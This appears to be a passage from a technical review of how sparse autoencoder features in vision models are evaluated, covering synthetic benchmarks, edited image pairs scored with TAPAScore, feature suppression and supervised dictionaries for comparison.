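| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

They take this as confirmation that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery. The result does show that an SAE can explain 84% of the variance and still recover the true features poorly. But the SAE types ranked in almost the same order on both scores, so reconstruction was a fairly good guide to which type had recovered more. Recovery scores also need to be compared with chance. In the 100-dimensional data, the best of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any true feature, so an average of 0.35 would mean that an SAE had learned nothing.

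### Collages and artificial images

Neither of those data sets has any spatial layout. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues use a benchmark closer to photographs. They paste distinct objects into collages, run the collages through a vision model, and check whether each object class has a feature that is active when the object is present. Because they choose which objects appear together, they can separate things that usually occur together in real scenes. A boat can appear without water, for example, so a water feature won't be mistaken for a boat feature. Klotz and colleagues object that the scenes lack visual richness, which may limit their use for larger SAEs. A dictionary of thousands of features will contain many for shadows, reflections or partly hidden objects, and collages contain few of these.

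Mencattini and colleagues generated patch vectors directly, without images, on a 16 × 16 grid. Some concepts spread smoothly over neighbouring patches, which they produced by blurring random noise and cutting it off at a threshold, and others were small spots at scattered positions. Because they knew which concepts were present at each patch, they could compare an ordinary SAE with their SPATIAL-SAE. They varied how smooth and how local the concepts were, and trained 300 matched pairs for each of four SAE types. The table gives the share of pairs in which the spatial version did better.

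| SAE type | Matching the true features | Active at the right patches (F1) | Fewer mixed meanings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

For three of the four types, the SAE with the worse reconstruction nearly always had the better features. This is the clearest case of conflict between reconstruction and feature quality, because both are measured against a known answer and the pairs differ only in the SAE. The two don't always conflict, since the spatial version of JumpReLU did better on both.

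Win rates count any rise in F1 as a win, so they show how consistent an advantage is but not how large. Mencattini and colleagues report the size of the gain from one part of the method, the penalty that encourages neighbouring patches to share features. At a well-chosen strength, the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points over the same SAE without it.

The data also suit SPATIAL-SAE, because they consist of a smooth part and a local part added together, and the method divides its features into a smooth group and a local group. The researchers did avoid sampling from the exact statistical model behind SPATIAL-SAE, because a win would then have been unsurprising. An ordinary SAE would have a better chance on data in which most concepts had ragged outlines or followed the edges of objects.

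### How far the results carry over to photographs

We can partly check this because some of the same methods have also been run on real activations. On the artificial data, SPATIAL-SAE with TopK always recovered the features better and reconstructed worse. Mencattini and colleagues found that it also matched the annotated classes better and reconstructed worse on DINOv2 vectors from ADE20K. The effect went in the same direction, but we could not have estimated its size from the artificial data.

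TopK SAEs did better than the other types on artificial data, but when Korznikov and colleagues tested them on Gemma, the same frozen baselines were as competitive with TopK SAEs as with the other types. The researchers conclude that TopK's good recovery on artificial data was an artifact of the simple setup.

They also argue that realistic data could only make recovery harder, so failure on a simple test is decisive. Their results don't fully support this. The three SAE types that recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common did slightly better when frequencies varied, which is the more realistic case. Simplifying the data can make a test harder in some ways. For example, when every feature is equally common, training doesn't favor learning any one of them first.

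A more general limitation is that artificial vectors are built as sums of fixed directions, and whether a vision model represents dogs that way is part of what we want to find out. A benchmark also contains only the kinds of feature its designers thought of. These data sets, for example, have no counterpart to the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which are active everywhere except on their object.

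The finding most likely to hold for photographs is that SAEs miss rare concepts, because it has appeared in both settings. It fits the missing feature for purple underparts in the bird photographs and the lower scores for small fish parts.

### Different features from the same data

Retraining the SAE is another test that needs no labels. If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, a second SAE that differs only in its random starting weights should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that this often doesn't happen.

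In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's vectors are sums of a few "atomic" features from a fixed set. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers the most common features first. Larger SAEs add rarer features and keep the common ones. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both data sets.

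They tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For PCA, the figure was usually zero and at most 15%. Broad features that had split into narrower ones at a medium size sometimes reappeared alongside them in the largest SAEs. If vision models behave the same way, a missing "dog" feature in an SAE with 16,384 features might only mean that the SAE is too small to hold both "dog" and the breeds.

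The theory guarantees only the common features, so runs can differ in the others. It also depends on training getting close to the best possible loss, which three of the four SAE types evidently didn't do on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The experiments used text, and a match rate of 70% leaves 30% of the features without a stable counterpart.

Researchers can check a claim about an object by repeating the search in several training runs. They need to report more than the average score, because different features can produce the same average in every run. One SAE might divide dogs into puppies and adults, and another into indoor and outdoor dogs. If each split is even, all four features get the same F1, but none has a counterpart in the other run. Comparing coalitions of features would show that both SAEs cover the same dogs.

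A feature that appears in every training run is more likely to reflect something in the model than one that appears only once. It can still have the wrong name, because every run can learn the same tennis feature and every search for "sports ball" can mistakenly select it.

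## Changing the image or the feature

F1 couldn't show whether the feature that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label responds to the ball or to the tennis court around it. Testing the feature on a photograph of a tennis match with only the ball removed would settle the question, which testing it on more ordinary photographs wouldn't do.

Removing the ball from the image tests whether the feature responds to the object. Researchers can also change the feature's value inside the model, which tests whether the model's output depends on it. The two tests can disagree. If a classifier uses a water feature to recognise boats, that feature would pass the second test but fail the first, because it would stay active when the boat is removed and the water remains. A boat feature that the classifier ignores would pass only the first.

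### Pairs of pictures that differ in one respect

Klotz and colleagues made two collections of image pairs with FLUX.2, an image generator that can also edit existing pictures. For synCUB, the generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted. It receives the original photograph, a second photograph of a bird with the desired attribute, and an instruction to keep the first bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, the generator removes every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. The researchers didn't add objects to these scenes, because a car in place of a table would look unrealistic.

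Many of the edits failed, so the researchers trained a classifier on the original photographs and flagged every pair in which it got the changed label wrong on either picture.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | One attribute replaces another | One kind of object disappears |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Labels covered | 43 attributes | 79 of 80 categories |
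| Pairs that people checked | Flagged pairs | Every pair kept |

For synCOCO, people reviewed all 2,504 pairs that had passed the classifier and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object remained. They also reviewed 1,488 flagged pairs, giving priority to rare objects, and accepted 63%.

For synCUB, people reviewed only the roughly 1,650 pairs that the classifier had flagged, and removed 130. To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and judged all 300 without knowing which had been flagged. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and concluded that at most about 10% of synCUB is faulty. The true figure may be a little higher, because at a rejection rate of 20.7% the first review would have removed about 340 pairs instead of 130. By the standard of the second review, 12% to 16% of the remaining pairs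 are faulty, depending on whether the 150 flagged pairs came from before or after the first review.

### From pairs to a score

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) starts with the coalitions that matching pursuit has chosen on ordinary photographs. For pair $p$, let $z_p$ be 1 if the coalition is active on the original picture and 0 if it isn't, and let $\hat{z}_p$ be the same for the edited picture. The average change over $P$ pairs is

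$$\Delta = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} (\hat{z}_p - z_p)$$

In synCUB, each pair gives one change for the attribute that the edit adds and another for the attribute that it removes. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

A good coalition activates when its attribute appears and deactivates when the attribute disappears, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ should be positive and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ negative. In synCOCO, nothing is added, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero.

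For example, if the coalition for "umbrella" is active on 70% of the original pictures and 25% of the edited ones, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.45 and the score is 0.45. If a tennis feature matched to "sports ball" is active on 60% of the original pictures and 58% of the edited ones, its score is only 0.02, even if its F1 is high.

The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, so scores from the two collections aren't directly comparable. The umbrella coalition can't reach 1, because it can't switch off on the 30% of originals where it wasn't active. A low score can therefore mean either that a coalition responds to the surroundings or that it misses most of the objects. Dividing the score by the share of originals on which the coalition is active separates these cases. The result is 0.64 for the umbrella coalition and 0.03 for the tennis feature.

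Scores for single objects are imprecise. The average category in synCOCO has only 32 pairs, so a score of 0.45 for "umbrella" would have a margin of error of about ±0.17. The overall score is more precise, but it averages over pairs rather than categories, which gives extra weight to common categories such as "person".

### Where matching and TAPAScore disagree

Klotz and colleagues tested whether F1 is a reliable guide to how features respond to edits. Using CLIP, they calculated the correlation between matching scores and TAPAScores across SAE types and dictionary sizes. On the bird pictures, the correlation was positive for every matching method and strongest for coalitions chosen by $F_{0.5}$. On the everyday scenes, it was close to zero for coalitions and negative for single features.

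The matching score and TAPAScore disagree mostly for large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. With BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two scores rose and fell together. On everyday scenes, both scores improved up to about 512 or 1,024 features. Beyond that, TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs even though matching didn't get worse, and it fell for JumpReLU SAEs at 4,096. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScores were lower overall.

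The researchers conclude that an oversized dictionary can match the labels better while responding less to the objects themselves, and they recommend moderate sizes. Another possible explanation is that TAPAScore depends more on recall than F1 does. For example, suppose two coalitions both switch off every time their object disappears. One has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4, and the other has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7. The first has the higher F1, 0.55 against 0.51, but its TAPAScore would be around 0.4 and the second's around 0.7. Features in larger dictionaries tend to be active on fewer images, so recall could be falling even as F1 rises. Reporting how often each coalition was active on the original images would show how much of the decline in TAPAScore comes from lower recall.

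The effect was also weaker with DINOv2. On everyday scenes, TAPAScore fell only slightly at the largest dictionary sizes. On birds, it stayed fairly stable for BatchTopK SAEs and was highest for Matryoshka SAEs with the largest dictionaries. The best dictionary size for CLIP may therefore be a poor choice for another model.

Comparing matching methods gives clearer evidence that TAPAScore adds information. On COCO, the method that uses activation strength had a lower TAPAScore than the pursuit at nearly every dictionary size, including those where both methods matched the labels about equally well. Two groups of features can therefore fit the labels about equally well but respond differently when the object disappears.

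The correlations compare whole SAEs, with one point for each type and size. They don't show whether the labels with the highest F1 *within* an SAE are also the ones whose features respond best to edits. That matters more to a researcher who has one SAE and wants to know whether to trust its umbrella feature. Researchers could test this with the same image pairs.

### Side effects of an edit

An edit may also affect features unrelated to the removed object. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often coalitions for untouched attributes changed state. The mean was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they consider low. But each coalition is either on or off, so 0.21 means that about one in five changed state in a typical bird edit. Some of these changes are legitimate, because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow. In a TopK SAE, removing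 an object can also free some of the 32 active slots, so that other features become active.

The low drift on synCOCO may understate the side effects of editing. A typical scene contains few of the 80 object categories, so most untouched coalitions start inactive and can only switch on. The umbrella coalition, however, starts active on most of its pictures, and any disturbance might switch it off. A better comparison would use other objects in the same scene. If removing the umbrella also switched off the car coalition in 20% of the pictures that show a car, a similar share of the umbrella coalition's response could be a side effect of editing.

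The edited pictures seem to differ from ordinary photographs in other ways. The classifier used for checking had an F1 of 0.63 on original COCO photographs but 0.42 on the synthetic ones. For birds, its F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Another useful control would be to erase a piece of background as large as the object and count how many coalitions change.

Removal alone also can't identify the concept precisely. If the only animal in a picture is a dog, removing it switches off an "animal" feature as well as a "dog" feature. Replacing the dog with a cat would distinguish them. The edits in synCUB similarly replace one attribute of a bird with another. A feature for any breast pattern could correctly switch on when a solid breast becomes spotted, but it would stay on when a spotted breast becomes striped.

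A feature can also be too narrow and still pass. One that is active only on tennis matches with a visible ball will switch off when the ball is removed, even if it never responds to a football. Adding a ball to a picture of a kitchen or a beach would reveal this, though the edited picture may look odd.

The choice of objects in synCOCO makes the test easier too. For each scene, the researchers removed the kind of object with the fewest instances, choosing the largest in a tie. The collection therefore favours prominent objects that appear once, and scores on it may not apply to distant or crowded objects.

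### Suppressing a feature

Stevens and colleagues, whose study of CLIP found the Brazil feature, suppress a feature by lowering its value and adding the SAE's reconstruction error back. With $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{e} + W_{\text{dec}} f(\mathbf{x})' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the old and new values of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The vector therefore moves only along that direction.

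For one set of experiments, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each patch's ADE20K class from DINOv2's vectors. Its mean IoU was 35.1%, well below the best segmentation systems but good enough to show changes. They then suppressed a feature at every patch, passed the vectors through DINOv2's final layer, and compared the probe's predictions before and after.

Suppressing a "sand" feature on a beach picture changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water", while the rest of the scene stayed much the same. In other pictures, suppressing a feature made a painting or a toilet disappear from the segmentation. When a "bed" feature was suppressed, the probe labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table". Suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars from a street scene, but also a van, so "vehicle" might be a better name for the feature.

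The same approach worked on birds. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing one for yellow feathers changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. These changes are more informative than a drop in accuracy because the newly predicted species lacks the property the feature is named for.

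Stevens and colleagues interpret the unchanged predictions elsewhere in a scene as evidence that the features are nearly independent. This evidence is weaker than it appears if suppression sets the feature's value to zero. Under the equation above, a patch where the sand feature was already zero doesn't change, so its prediction can change only through attention in the final layer. The unchanged predictions mainly show that the feature was inactive in those areas, which its activation map would also show.

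The larger limitation is that all these cases are chosen examples, so we don't know how often suppression works. *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for the researchers' code, outlines a more systematic test that selects features for every ADE20K class, suppresses them, and records the probe's results for each class before and after. If suppressing the "sand" features lowered the IoU for sand by 30 points and for other classes by one point on average, that would be much stronger evidence than a single beach image. Suppressing random features with similar activation would show how much damage to expect from any edit.

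### Turning a feature edit into a picture

To see which visual property a feature edit changes, Gu and colleagues decode the edited vectors back into an image. They multiply a feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$, which changes the patch vector to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\gamma - 1) f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Values of $\gamma$ below 1 weaken the feature and values above 1 strengthen it. The method edits only the patches that supply most of the feature's activation. It then passes all the patches through the encoder's last layer and gives the result to a decoder trained to generate images from such vectors. In one example, the top images suggested that a feature might represent a bird's tail, its pose or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter but did not change the pose, which suggested that the feature represented white tail feathers.

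To test whether these reconstructions help, the researchers showed GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about a feature. The model had to choose which of two new images activated the feature more. The images in each pair were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. Each row of the table covers 1,000 features with five pairs each, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy. "Weak images" are images that activate the feature only weakly.

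| Data set and vision model | Top images only (%) | Top images and reconstructions (%) | Top and weak images (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
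| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the top images improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by no more than 2.8 points. The smallest gains, of half a point, could easily be due to chance. In the eighth setting, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, more than it rose in any other. The researchers note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, so the right image is easier to identify without reconstructions, which could explain a small gain but not a loss.

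Weak images helped more than reconstructions in every row, and they require no decoder. The reconstructions still provided some extra information, since adding them to both kinds of image improved accuracy in the same seven settings.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether their edits changed the feature's activation as intended. They put each reconstructed image back through the encoder and the SAE, and compared the feature's new activation with its activation for an unedited reconstruction. For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. If a reconstruction is meant to strengthen a feature but doesn't increase its activation, it is doubtful evidence of what the feature represents.

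The figure was much better for class-token features, at 87.0%. The decoder can't use the class token, so the researchers calculated which patch features most influence the target feature and edited those together. The target changed more selectively when they combined at least 32 patch features, and the visual effect levelled off at about 128. For one class-token feature, the most influential patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature, and others represented colour or shape. A single feature for the whole image can therefore depend on dozens of patch features, few of which would have the same name.

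### A supervised yardstick for control

If editing a feature has only a small effect, it's hard to know whether the SAE is at fault or whether no edit at that point in the model would have done better. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) address this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a second dictionary from labels and comparing the SAE with it. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary".

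Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The supervised direction for each value is the average activation vector of the sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{next name is Mary}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtract $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Anna}}$. They then compare the model's prediction with the one it makes when they insert the activation from a sentence that has Anna in that role. Edit accuracy is the share of edits for which the two predictions match.

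For an SAE, they remove or add at most two features and measure edit accuracy in the same way. But a feature for one exact combination of names and order could make a perfect edit by overwriting everything. They therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed features supplied. Feature $i$ contributes

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{(f_i \mathbf{d}_i) \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2}$$

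and the weights of all active features add up to 1. A good edit reaches high accuracy while removing little weight.

ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, came close to it. These two did best when the researchers chose the features that brought the activation closest to the desired one. They were less competitive when the researchers chose those with the highest F1 for the attribute, so the feature that best matches an attribute isn't always the best one for changing it.

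These results come from one narrow task, and the successful SAEs were trained on sentences from it. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues also point out that the researcher has to choose the attributes, and a poor choice would make the standard of comparison unreliable.

The method should carry over to vision, but subtracting the average vector of umbrella pictures would also remove some of the context, because those pictures contain rain and streets as well as umbrellas. Averaging the differences between the vectors of original and edited pictures in synCOCO would instead give an umbrella direction with most of the scene held constant. Researchers could then compare the effects of suppressing the umbrella feature and subtracting this direction.

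### When an edit has no effect

A feature can matter even if removing it doesn't change the classifier's prediction, especially when several features carry the same concept. For example, if three dog features each contribute 2 points to a "dog" score of 6, and the next-best class, "cat", scores 3, removing one dog feature lowers the "dog" score to 4 and the classifier still predicts "dog".

| Dog features suppressed | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Prediction |
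|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | Dog |
| One | 4 | 3 | Dog |
| Two | 2 | 3 | Cat |
| Three | 0 | 3 | Cat |

Suppressing any one of the three features leaves the answer at "dog", so testing them separately would make each seem unimportant. The difference between the scores is more informative because it falls from 3 to 1 after the first edit. For this reason, Makelov and colleagues use the equivalent difference between the two names. Suppressing all three features at once would also reveal the effect, but it wouldn't show that each one represents dogs.

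Adding the reconstruction error back can also make an edit fail, because any information about dogs that the SAE did not capture is still in $\mathbf{e}$. The classifier may then recognise the dog even after every dog feature is removed. To check for this, Makelov and colleagues replaced each activation with the average activation plus its error. If the model still performs the task well, the error contains much of the relevant information, and a failed edit is weak evidence about the features. If performance drops sharply, the information was in the reconstruction, and the researcher has probably suppressed the wrong features or too few of them.

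A supervised direction helps to interpret the remaining failures. If subtracting neither the direction nor the matched feature changes the output, the model may not use the concept at that layer for that task, or the direction may be poor. If subtracting only the direction changes the output, the SAE has no single feature that controls the concept as well as the supervised direction does. The matched feature could still be an accurate dog detector, and removing dogs from photographs would test this.
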